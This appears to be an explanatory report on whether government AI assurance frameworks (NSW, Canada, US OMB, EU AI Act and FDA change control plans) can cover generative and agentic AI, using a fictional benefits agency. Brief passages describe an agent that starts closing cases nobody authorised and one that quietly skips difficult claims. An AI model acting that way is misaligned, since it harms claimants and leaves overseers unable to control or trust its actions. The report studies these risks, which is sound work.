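# Can government AI assurance built for static systems cover generative and agentic AI?

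## What AI assurance is and what it takes for granted

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, so that someone can decide whether to rely on it. The UK government describes this work as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term from accountancy through cyber security and quality management to AI. Some methods, such as risk assessment, rely mostly on judgement and suit questions that are hard to measure well. Stricter methods include bias audits, which examine a system's inputs and outputs for unfair differences; conformity assessments, which demonstrate that a product meets set requirements before it goes on the market; and formal verification, which often relies on mathematical proof.

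Governments apply these methods to the AI they use themselves. In 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales became the first government to make an AI assurance framework compulsory. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 30 of 36 member countries now have at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector.

### How an agency approves a system

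A fictional benefits agency is choosing among three versions of a system to help with claims from the public. Version A is a classifier, a program that sorts each claim into "complete" or "incomplete" and flags the incomplete ones for staff. Version B is a language model that drafts letters to claimants. Version C is an agent that reads claims, requests missing documents and updates the agency's records. Version C is close to what governments have in mind. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists reviewing applications, checking them against eligibility rules and retrieving files among the possible uses of agents.

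In each case, the provider is the company that builds or supplies the model or system, and the deployer is the agency that uses it.

To get version A approved, staff would usually describe which claims it covers, which office uses it and what happens to a flagged claim, and then rate the risk. Under the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), agencies do this case by case, because risk depends on the setting and the data. A classifier that only moves a claim into a clerk's queue would probably be rated low risk.

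The next step is testing. Under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, a test requirement has to state the claim, the test method, the criterion for passing, the population, the workload, the version, and how to treat uncertainty. For version A, the requirement might be that release 2.1 catches at least 95% of incomplete claims in a random sample of 2,000 incomplete housing claims from last year, at the usual daily volume, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. If the agency changes the release or uses the classifier on disability claims, that requirement no longer describes what it is running.

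A named officer then reads the evidence and decides whether to sign the approval, which formally allows the agency to use the system. Approval is separate from assurance, and even thorough testing can lead to a refusal. By signing, the officer also accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Here, the classifier may miss one in twenty incomplete claims, and the residual risk is that clerks won't catch all of those later.

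After sign-off, the agency monitors the system and reassesses it when something important changes. The Australian framework adopts the OECD's four phases of a system's life (design, verification, deployment, and operation with monitoring), with reviews between them, and allows that risks may need re-evaluation "where a significant change occurs at any phase". A reassessment trigger is a change that obliges an agency to repeat all or part of an assessment. As written, the Australian process therefore continues after approval, but reassessment depends on somebody noticing a change and recognising that it is significant.

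### What "static" means, and the five assumptions

People call an AI system static in several senses, and a system may be static in one sense but not in another. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, may stay fixed. The whole configuration may stay the same, including the instructions, connected data and tools. The system may always give the same output for the same input. Or its surroundings may stay the same, with the same sorts of claims arriving under the same rules. For approval, the useful sense is broad, and a static system is one that keeps the version, range of outputs, purpose and powers it had when the agency assessed it.

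Even version A fits this only roughly. If the agency redesigns its claim form, the classifier's error rate can change even though nobody has changed the code. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government teams, says that testing AI differs from testing ordinary software because data shifts, AI behaves probabilistically, and it may act autonomously or opaquely.

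The process described above rests on five assumptions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find similar premises in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that borrows much of its method from product safety rules. The Act's drafters, they argue, tacitly assumed that one can bound a system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that clear roles settle who is responsible. For an agency the assumptions come to this:

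1. Fixed version. Test results describe the system that the testers ran, so they carry over only if the agency goes on running that system.
2. Bounded output. Testers can generalise from a sample of outputs only if they know roughly what range they are sampling from.
3. Defined purpose. A risk rating belongs to a particular use, and nobody can rate a use that nobody has named.
4. No independent action. While a person stands between the output and its effect, there is still a chance to catch a wrong output before it does harm.
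5. One identifiable responsible body. Whoever accepts the residual risk needs the authority to accept it and enough information to know what it is.

Version B can behave differently in June than it did in the March test, even if its weights are frozen. The weights are the numbers inside a language model, and in a deployed model they usually don't change as it reads claims. But the provider may have replaced the model behind the same product name, or someone at the agency may have edited the standing instructions. If the system uses retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, its letters change whenever the document store changes, and an out-of-date benefit rate left in the store can end up in a letter. The software also normally picks each word partly by chance, so one claim can produce two different letters on the same afternoon.

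Under the EU AI Act, a change should reopen an approval if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and that it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reads this test as excluding retrieval, learning from context within a session, and choosing among documented tools, provided that the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. Updating the weights from live use may well count if the original assessment did not cover it. The paper identifies the hardest case as an agent that accumulates memory from one session to the next, or combines its tools in ways that nobody anticipated, because its behaviour can drift a long way without any change to its weights.

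### Generative models and agents

Generative AI models produce open-ended text, images or code in response to a prompt, whereas older systems mainly analyse data and make predictions. Of the five assumptions, bounded output holds least well for generative AI. Version B can give practically infinitely many answers, including a courteous, fluent letter that misstates the law, while version A can give only two. The assumption of a defined purpose is also weaker, because a model that drafts letters can just as well summarise a medical report or translate a complaint, and only the agency's rules keep staff from using it that way. Whether the version stays fixed depends on how the provider manages updates. Version B still takes no independent action, at least formally, because a clerk reads each letter before it goes out.

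An agent is a system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools with limited human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. In *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), a person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents, and *What agentic AI is and does* treats "agent" and "agentic AI" as related but not interchangeable. An officer deciding on approval already faces the main problem with a single agent that has access to the records.

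Version C strains all five assumptions. It contains a language model, so the same problems with version and output apply. Its purpose, "process claims", doesn't specify which steps it will take. If it chooses one of six tools at each of ten steps, there are about 60 million possible sequences, not counting what it writes at each step. It also changes records itself. The agency can partly restore the assumption this breaks by putting a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each update before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can intervene.

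An agent meant only to draft text can end up taking actions because of the system it is connected to. In an illustrative case from the Government of Canada, an agency sets up an agent that should only draft replies and route cases. But the ticketing system automatically marks a ticket as resolved after certain replies, so during a busy period the agent starts closing cases, which nobody authorized it to do, and some clients get incomplete service. An assessor who looked at the model alone would have missed this, which is a good reason to test the assembled system, as *AI-GRACE* recommends.

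The remaining difficulty is deciding who is responsible. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, EU law regulates both the model and the system, and there may be a model provider, a system provider and a deployer with separate duties. An agency can hold more than one of these roles. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the division between provider and deployer collapses once a deployer takes an openly available model, wraps it in software that lets it run in a loop, and connects it to a live database. "Collapses" seems too strong, since the law can treat that deployer as a system provider as well. The practical worry remains that an agency doing this would owe a provider's duties for a system whose central part someone else trained.

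### Extend the frameworks, or replace one-time approval?

Some argue that governments can extend the frameworks they have. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent meets every element of the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and that the Act already deals in principle with the risks that agents amplify. On this view, the missing piece is engineering. They propose that providers take dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policy settings, and compare its behaviour with the baseline from the original assessment. Providers would also set thresholds at which drift triggers a reassessment, and write down how they will decide whether a change is substantial. Canada's guidance on agents for its own departments similarly builds on its existing principles for generative AI. The consultancy BCG, drawing on documents and about 20 interviews across ten countries, urges governments to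 make existing assurance more usable instead of adding another layer of policy. Even so, BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) describes many current frameworks as better suited to "earlier, more bounded AI models". The web summary, BCG's *Trust Imperative 5*, includes among its priorities a move from static approval to assurance in stages over a system's life.

The other camp thinks one-time approval is the wrong instrument. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the AI Act covers agents but argue that it fits them poorly. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which can all change after the assessment. What a regulator learns before a product reaches the market may therefore be accurate at the time but miss what matters later. They open with an example in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, at a loss. A later version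 did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. This is one anecdote about small sums, but it is hard to see how the newspaper could have learned what to expect from a certificate issued after the good run.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) makes a related argument from cyber security, where periodic compliance audits failed to keep up with fast-moving threats. The usual alternative is continuous assurance, which means collecting and checking evidence throughout a system's use. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026), agents are checked on a schedule and again after any change to the model, data sources, permissions or tools.

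The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Gardhouse and colleagues grant that the Act's approach is arguably appropriate for generative AI, which would leave version B inside the existing process. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, but they concede that validated methods for measuring drift in systems of several agents hardly exist. (EU lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.) Both camps want monitoring after deployment. Both also write mainly about a law for products on a market, so their conclusions apply to an agency's internal sign-off only by analogy.

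The main disagreement is over whether an agency can set meaningfully tight limits on an agent's behaviour before deployment and then detect when the agent exceeds them. If it can, the officer approves those limits and the usual sequence still applies, with more triggers for reassessment. Otherwise, the officer's approval covers very little of the agent's behaviour. Current methods do not settle this. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds them vague about how to turn records of an agent's steps, monitoring results, human overrides and retest triggers into evidence that a reviewer can examine.

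Continuous checks are not enough on their own either. The scheme in *Toward Continuous Assurance* checks for operational failures and does not try to prove that an agent's open-ended work is correct. It would detect that version C had lost access to the document store, but might well miss that it was misreading a rule about savings. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that some requirements should not be left to runtime controls. When nobody can observe the relevant facts while the agent runs, control has to come from earlier choices about design, process and vendor.

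Whether such a boundary is possible is partly an empirical question, and very different kinds of evidence bear on it. The texts of government frameworks show what an agency must ask before approval, but not how well anyone answers. Rules for medical devices, aircraft and banks show how regulators in those fields decide which changes an existing approval can cover, though mostly for products narrower than a language model. Calculations and experiments can show the limits of what a passed test proves. Studies of human reviewers measure whether people catch a machine's errors, which matters a great deal for version B, whose main safeguard is a clerk reading letters. Pilots, interviews and audits come closest to daily practice, but they often have few participants or rely on an agency reporting on itself. An incident proves that a failure can happen but gives almost no idea how often. Legal analysis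 can identify who would probably be held responsible for version C's mistakes, but much of it remains prediction until courts decide cases.

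## What general government frameworks ask, and which questions still work

General frameworks apply to an agency's AI whatever sector the agency works in. Those of New South Wales, Canada and the United States cover a government's own use of AI, while the EU's AI Act covers anyone who supplies or uses it, including public bodies. Checked against the five assumptions, these frameworks are better suited to systems that act independently than to systems whose version keeps changing or whose purpose nobody has specified.

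### New South Wales, 2022

The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* dates from March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The state redesigned it in 2026, but the original is an early and unusually explicit example of its type. Staff rate the risks on a five-step scale, answer 25 questions and record their reasons. They decide whether the project continues as it is, continues with extra safeguards or stops. Some answers have fixed consequences. For instance, a team that never considered a non-AI alternative must not proceed.

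The rating depends mainly on what the agency does with the system:

- Very low: analysis of old, non-sensitive data.
- Low: alerts for staff, or automatic actions such as opening a door, with minimal potential for harm.
- Midrange: recommendations that a person acts on and that could do some harm. A public-facing chatbot is one of the examples.
- High: decisions that the system carries out within a set range, referring exceptions to a person, as in a loan application system. Automatic safety functions such as anti-lock brakes also belong here.
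- Very high: decisions that the system carries out without human input and that can harm people's wellbeing. The examples include self-driving cars and "autonomous benefits eligibility reviews".

Version A, the classifier, rates low if a wrong flag does the claimant little harm, but midrange fits better if it holds up someone's rent money for a month. Version B, which drafts letters, is midrange because a clerk acts on the draft and bad advice can do harm. Version C, the agent, is high if the agency limits it to a set range and it hands unusual claims to staff, and very high if it can stop someone's benefit on its own. The agency could also have a clerk approve every update and argue that version C is midrange, since the agent would then only be making recommendations. That argument depends entirely on how carefully the clerk checks the updates, which the scale does not measure.

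A project rated midrange needs its own legal advice and a pilot. If the risk is still midrange after safeguards, the self-assessment goes to a review body. The agency doesn't have to follow the body's recommendations, but it should document its reasons for rejecting them.

The questionnaire's row on sensitive data gives odd results for all three versions. Staff rate sensitive data, such as health information, by the size of the group it could identify, and a group of fewer than five people counts as very high risk. That makes sense for statistics, but a benefit claim identifies one person, so any system that reads claims mentioning an illness starts at the top of the scale, whether it sorts the claims, writes about them or changes them. The agency can enter a lower rating once safeguards are in place, but staff can't use this row to distinguish version A from version C.

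The framework also divides systems into operational and non-operational ones. An operational system has a real-world effect, either by prompting a person to act or by acting itself, and it often runs on live data. A non-operational system mostly produces analysis from historical data. The agency must pause an operational system that has no performance measures, but it can keep using a non-operational one without them and treat the results as indicative. Versions A and C are clearly operational, as is version B when it drafts a reply to a current claim. If a manager then uses the same model to summarise last year's complaints, that use is non-operational. Because the classification depends on the use, a general-purpose model needs either several assessments or one at the stricter level.

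Four Responsible Officers must complete the assessment or confirm its result, and nobody may hold two of the roles. One is responsible for the use of the AI's insights and decisions, one for the project's outcomes, one for technical performance and one for data governance. This arrangement is sound for version A because the person who wants the classifier isn't the person who judges its error rate. In version B, the technical officer is responsible for a model that another company trained and can replace.

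The role of the officer responsible for use is hard to apply to Version C. It depends on a person deciding to rely on an insight, but an agent produces the insight and acts on it in one step. The agency needs someone responsible for what the agent is allowed to access or change. The closest role is data governance, which the glossary defines as covering "who can take what actions with what information". That definition would fit an agent's permissions well, although the drafters presumably had staff in mind.

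All four officers work for the agency, and the question on procurement is the main one that covers the supplier. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, expected the effects to reach suppliers through tenders and advised them to prepare a package of policies, procedures and security documents. These documents describe the company, but the agency would still not know which model it will be running later.

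This framework also addresses systems that act autonomously or keep learning. In 2022, it placed an "unconstrained autonomous system" at the top of its scale. It requires periodic review of services in operation and a pilot before any system is scaled up. For systems that keep learning, it recommends weekly checks at moderate risk and monthly checks at low risk. Operational projects that go ahead at high or very high risk must plan regular external audits. If staff can't answer a question, they must treat it as a midrange risk, start with a pilot and watch for harm. That is a sensible default for a model whose training data only the provider has seen, although a pilot won't reveal the data.

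The top of the scale is in some tension with the state's ethics policy, which, as the framework summarises it, rules out unilateral AI decisions that affect citizens or their human rights. An agency could therefore rate a fully independent version C as very high risk, meet every requirement for that rating and still breach the policy.

### The exemption for commercial products

An agency need not assess a widely available commercial application if it uses the application as intended and without customisation. Examples include satnavs, QR code readers, smoke detectors and digital thermometers. The exemption is reasonable for these products because most of them do one thing, and answering 25 questions about a thermometer would be excessive.

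Suppose the benefits agency buys 200 subscriptions to an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot is commercial and widely available, and the agency has not customised it. Providers market such chatbots for drafting, summarising and answering questions about almost anything, so drafting a letter to a claimant is hard to describe as an unintended use. As worded, the exemption applies. Version B might run on the same underlying model, but the agency has customised it by adding standing instructions and a store of current benefit rates, so it needs the legal advice, the pilot and probably the external review. An agency that takes the trouble to customise its tool therefore faces the full assessment, while clerks at another can paste claims into a chatbot without any assessment.

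Privacy law and the state's security policy still apply to the chatbot, and the framework doesn't claim to list every requirement. A strict reader could also insist that intended use means the use the agency authorised. But the list of exempt products also includes a "personal digital assistant". The drafters probably meant something like Siri, but a reader today could easily count a chatbot as one. Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the exemption mentions only customisation and omits the condition about intended use. That is one firm's summary, but it suggests that people remember the customisation condition better.

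The exemption also has no end date. If the provider later lets the chatbot send email or operate other software, the product remains exempt because it is still widely available and the agency still hasn't customised it. It could change from a drafting aid into an agent without anyone at the agency having to review it again. The exemption fails to account for changes in purpose and version, and it applies before anyone reaches the risk scale, where the chatbot's ability to act independently would count.

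### Canada and the United States

Canada's rules apply based on the decision a system is used for, rather than the type of product. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into production and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire, and its outcome determines which of the Directive's further requirements apply. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even where an officer makes the final decision.

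That test covers version A, because sorting claims is part of deciding them, and version C, whether or not a clerk approves its updates. Version B is less clear. A letter that only reports a decision arguably doesn't support one, but a letter asking for missing documents is a step towards a decision. The test probably also covers a clerk's use of a general chatbot to check whether a claim looks eligible. But an assessment might not happen in that case, because the duty to do one arises when a system goes into production, and a chatbot that staff simply start using never formally goes into production.

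Responsibility lies with the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme or another person whom the deputy head names. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that this other person must be a "senior official". The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior accountability and better testing and monitoring among the changes. The government also added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts to the assessment tool. A single senior owner is easier to identify than four officers, but is no better placed to know what a provider has changed.

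In the United States, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced the previous administration's and set seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a route of appeal, and feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices. An agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless it has a waiver.

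AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights or access to services. Agencies must presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims and determining whether someone remains eligible. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. That might succeed for version A if clerks really do reassess each flagged claim. Version B will often fall outside the definition, because it usually writes letters about decisions that somebody made on other grounds. Version C is high-impact as soon as its record updates determine who gets paid. A clerk's approval doesn't by itself change that, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The New South Wales agency could use such approval to argue that its agent was only midrange, but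 that argument doesn't work under this definition.

These rules cover fully autonomous systems, and their account of risk includes AI that works on a background task or "silently declines to take an action". An agent that quietly skips difficult claims would fit that description.

The testing rule also works for generative AI. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test in another way, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs. Agencies can do this with a hosted language model, although the memorandum does not specify how many queries are enough. An independent reviewer inside the agency then examines the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.

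These requirements have exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the same officer can waive individual practices. The memorandum's definition of an "AI system" also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A stand-alone chatbot probably still counts as an AI system, because it hardly fits that description. A writing assistant inside a word processor fits it almost exactly, even though it can draft the same letter as the chatbot. It is uncertain how much this exclusion removes in practice, because the memorandum's general scope refers to "AI", which it defines separately and more broadly. Vought also told agencies to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, which is likely to be the main control on version B.

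### The EU: what applies now

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", was published on 24 July 2026 and is in force. It delays the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Its recitals give late technical standards and late preparations in the member states as the reasons. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and the rest were still in development. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

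Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider's conformity assessment will have to cover areas including risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, all for a stated purpose. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so Version C would be high-risk if it does that. Version A might not be, because the Act lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment, though the authorities can challenge that classification. Version B would usually not be high-risk as long as it only writes up what staff have decided.

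General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that a chatbot marketed as a general assistant has no assessed purpose to compare later uses with. In one of the paper's examples, a company gives all its staff such an assistant. The personnel department still ranks job applicants by hand, but some people use the assistant to summarise CVs and others use it to compare candidates side by side. Nobody decided to deploy AI in recruitment, which is a high-risk use, and it is unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. If the assistant then gains tools and can plan, it may start doing high-risk work that no one assigned to it. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

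The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would answer part of this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends high-risk classification to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions in the service of a high-risk purpose. According to datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. This is close to the reverse of the New South Wales exemption, where a product's general availability helped take it out of the assessment. The guidelines are a consultation draft, so the final text may differ.

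### A new model, a new prompt, a new tool

Periodic review will eventually catch a replaced model, an edited prompt or an added tool, but an agency needs to know whether such a change immediately reopens the assessment.

When a supplier updates its model, the 2022 New South Wales framework calls for no specific response. It advises care over "planned changes in how the AI is used", but the agency neither planned the update nor changed how it uses the AI. The advice on weekly checks is for systems that train and adapt continuously, which a hosted model usually doesn't do between releases. Under Canada's Directive, as worded before the 2025 amendments, a department updates the assessment on a schedule and whenever "functionality or scope" changes. A new model that does the same job a little differently arguably changes neither.

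The American definition is better. A modification is significant if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A replacement model can easily make version B's test results misleading, but an agency often can't know whether it has until it runs a new evaluation. The memorandum requires monitoring that can detect changes after deployment, but only for high-impact uses, and version B often isn't one.

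In the EU, a substantial modification makes an AI system legally new and requires a new conformity assessment, though under general EU product guidance the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer one, markedly affecting accuracy, and finds that whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to define the first assessment broadly, so that as few later changes as possible require a new one.

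The timing of reviews matters. If an agency reviews version B every January and the provider replaces the model at the end of April and again at the end of August, the January tests describe the model in use for only four months of the year.

**A changed prompt** is probably the easiest change to miss, because it looks like ordinary editing. A manager adds an instruction to keep letters under 150 words, and version B begins to leave out the paragraph on appeal rights. Its purpose, scope and functions are the same as before, so the Canadian trigger probably doesn't apply. The American one should, if the use is high-impact and someone notices the change. For the EU, Schnurr proposes that official guidance list revised system prompts among the changes that can affect compliance, but only where they unlock new capabilities, which this one doesn't. A closer parallel in the paper is a personnel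 department that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting through the vendor's settings screen, which shifts the risk without changing any code or training data. Schnurr treats that case as unresolved.

**A new tool.** The texts cover this change best. Giving version C a tool that closes claims changes its functionality, which is enough for the Canadian trigger and very likely for the American one. Schnurr gives added tools and greater autonomy as an example of a change that can affect compliance under the AI Act if it wasn't foreseen in the first assessment. New South Wales has no explicit trigger, but the tool could move version C from high to very high on the scale, and an agency that reopened its form would see that at once.

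The triggers work less well when the change happens in another system that the assessed one depends on. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses the scores to set its alarm thresholds. The scoring system's provider recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on, and its performance may get worse although nobody has changed it. An agent that depends on half a dozen other systems is constantly exposed to this risk.

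The agency may not hear of a change, because the AI Act, according to Schnurr, largely doesn't specify how companies along the supply chain should notify one another of modifications. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, but warns that too broad a trigger for reassessment would discourage providers from improving their systems. The series in which the paper appeared had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow trigger. The warning is still reasonable, because the agency may well leave a known error in version B if fixing it means months of reassessment.

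As of June 2026, the Commission's guidance on substantial modification was still to come.

### Which questions carry over

The questions that still work best are about the agency and the people it deals with. What is the system for, and would something simpler do? Which law permits it? Whose data does it use? Who could it hurt, and how can they appeal? An agency can answer these as easily for a language model as for a classifier, because the answers don't depend much on how the software works. The legal question covers more for version C, since permission to read a claim doesn't include permission to change it.

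Questions about reversing harm suit agents better than they suited classifiers. The NSW Government distinguishes reversible from irreversible harm, and wants the users of an operational system to be confident that they can readily reverse any harm. This concern was slightly remote for version A, but for version C it becomes a practical task of checking, tool by tool, which actions staff can undo.

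The questions that no longer work mostly concern data and measurement. Staff in New South Wales have to explain why they selected their data and whether it reflects the people affected. An agency that rents a language model selected none of the training data and may never see it, although it can still answer these questions about the documents it supplies. The recommended performance measures include sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that the system catches. Version A has a sensitivity figure, but a letter has no single correct value to compare it with, so the agency has to break it into checkable facts, such as the benefit rate and the deadline. The form also treats different results on a rerun as a risk factor. Such differences are normal for a language model, so agencies can no longer use the answer to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

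| Question for the agency | Version B, which drafts letters | Version C, which acts on claims |
|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose, and is there a simpler way? | Carries over, if the agency limits other uses | Carries over, but the purpose no longer fixes the steps |
| What is the legal basis? | Carries over | Carries over, for each kind of action |
| Does it protect privacy? | Carries over, and extends to prompts and stored documents | Carries over, and extends to everything the tools can reach |
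| Who is affected, and can they appeal? | Carries over | Carries over, but an appeal needs a record of what the agent did |
| Can staff reverse the harm? | Carries over, mostly before the letter goes out | Matters more than before, tool by tool |
| Why this training data, and does it match the population? | Loses its meaning for a rented model | Loses its meaning for a rented model |
| How accurate is it? | Needs replacing with checks on particular facts | Needs replacing with checks on outcomes and side effects |
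| Would a rerun give the same result? | Loses its meaning, because variation is normal | Loses its meaning, because the steps may vary too |
| Which version did the agency assess? | Holds until the model, prompt or documents change | Holds until any of those, a tool or a connected system changes |
| Who is responsible? | Has an answer, but that person can't inspect the model | Has an answer, but nobody separately decides to use each output |

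## How regulators of medical devices, aircraft and banks treat AI that changes

General frameworks rarely specify which changes an existing approval covers. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and banks have had to decide this, because a bad update in their fields can kill a patient or bankrupt a lender. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for planned changes before making them. Aviation authorities have concentrated on models that stop learning before they enter service. US bank supervisors have had guidance on checking models since 2011, but their April 2026 revision left out generative and agentic AI.

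### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It learns, for instance from new cases added to its training data, and an update then puts the new version into use. The same scan could therefore get a different reading after an update.

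The AI devices the FDA had cleared by then were typically locked. Manufacturers usually had to return to the agency before significantly changing an algorithm, which is workable if they release one new version a year but impractical if the software retrains itself every night. FDA staff conceded that traditional device regulation "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies".

They also sorted changes by what the change affects. Retraining may make a device better at finding suspicious lesions in a mammogram. A manufacturer may add inputs, such as images from another company's CT scanner. It may also change the intended use, for example by presenting a result as a definitive diagnosis when it used to be an aid to diagnosis. One change can do several of these things at once.

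The definition of "locked" combines two properties: the system gives the same output for the same input, and it does not change with use. A language model can have the second without the first. Version B, the letter-drafting system, is not locked, because its output varies even when its weights are frozen, and it is not adaptive either, because it learns nothing from use. The distinction between locked and adaptive described the classifiers of 2019 reasonably well, but it is of little use for describing the systems that agencies now buy.

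### The predetermined change control plan

The procedure that grew out of the discussion paper depends less on that distinction. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes certain future changes and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it keeps to the plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers AI-enabled devices on all three main routes to market. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans on each route.

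A plan has three parts, which the FDA explained at length in the text that preceded the August 2025 reissue.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a limited number of them, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer has to state whether changes will be automatic or manual, whether they will go to every device or only to those at some hospitals, and roughly how often updates will come. Automatic updates are possible in principle, and the FDA suggests that manufacturers set limits on them. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

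The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update, including what users will be told. The manufacturer sets the criteria for passing in advance, so it can't adjust them to fit the results. The questions the FDA suggests answering include whether there is a plan to return devices to the previous version.

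The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of carrying out the plan and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks. For example, retraining on data from one large hospital could improve results on average but worsen them for children. The manufacturer would have to connect that risk to a test on children in the assessment.

The guidance is not binding, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself will usually require a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list the labelling and quality-system duties that come with a plan.

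### A change inside the plan and one outside it

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan permits the change if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

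The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose that the original model catches 90% of unstable patients and the retrained model is allowed to be up to two percentage points worse. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 2,000 unstable patients, and it also catches 90%. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the true rate is very probably above 88% and the model passes on sensitivity. With only 500 patients, the same score would have a margin of error of 2.6 points. The true rate could then plausibly be 87.4%, and the model would fail. If the model passes and false alarms have also fallen, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and records the change, and doesn't need to go back to the FDA.

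Every update is compared with the original device. If updates were instead compared with their predecessors and each could lose two percentage points, five updates could take the software from 90% to 80% without any of them breaking the rule. Comparing with the original largely removes Schnurr's worry that many small updates could add up to a substantial one, at least for whatever the test measures.

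In the example of a change outside the plan, the manufacturer retrains the same software and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins, with sensitivity and false alarms no worse than before. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability, but the plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so a new submission is needed even though the change is an improvement.

A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer made it. In another FDA example, the plan allows a company to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients. The company can't follow the protocol and uses a different reference standard for what counts as a correct answer. It has to apply again, even though the plan allowed the retraining.

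### What the FDA's advisers said about generative devices

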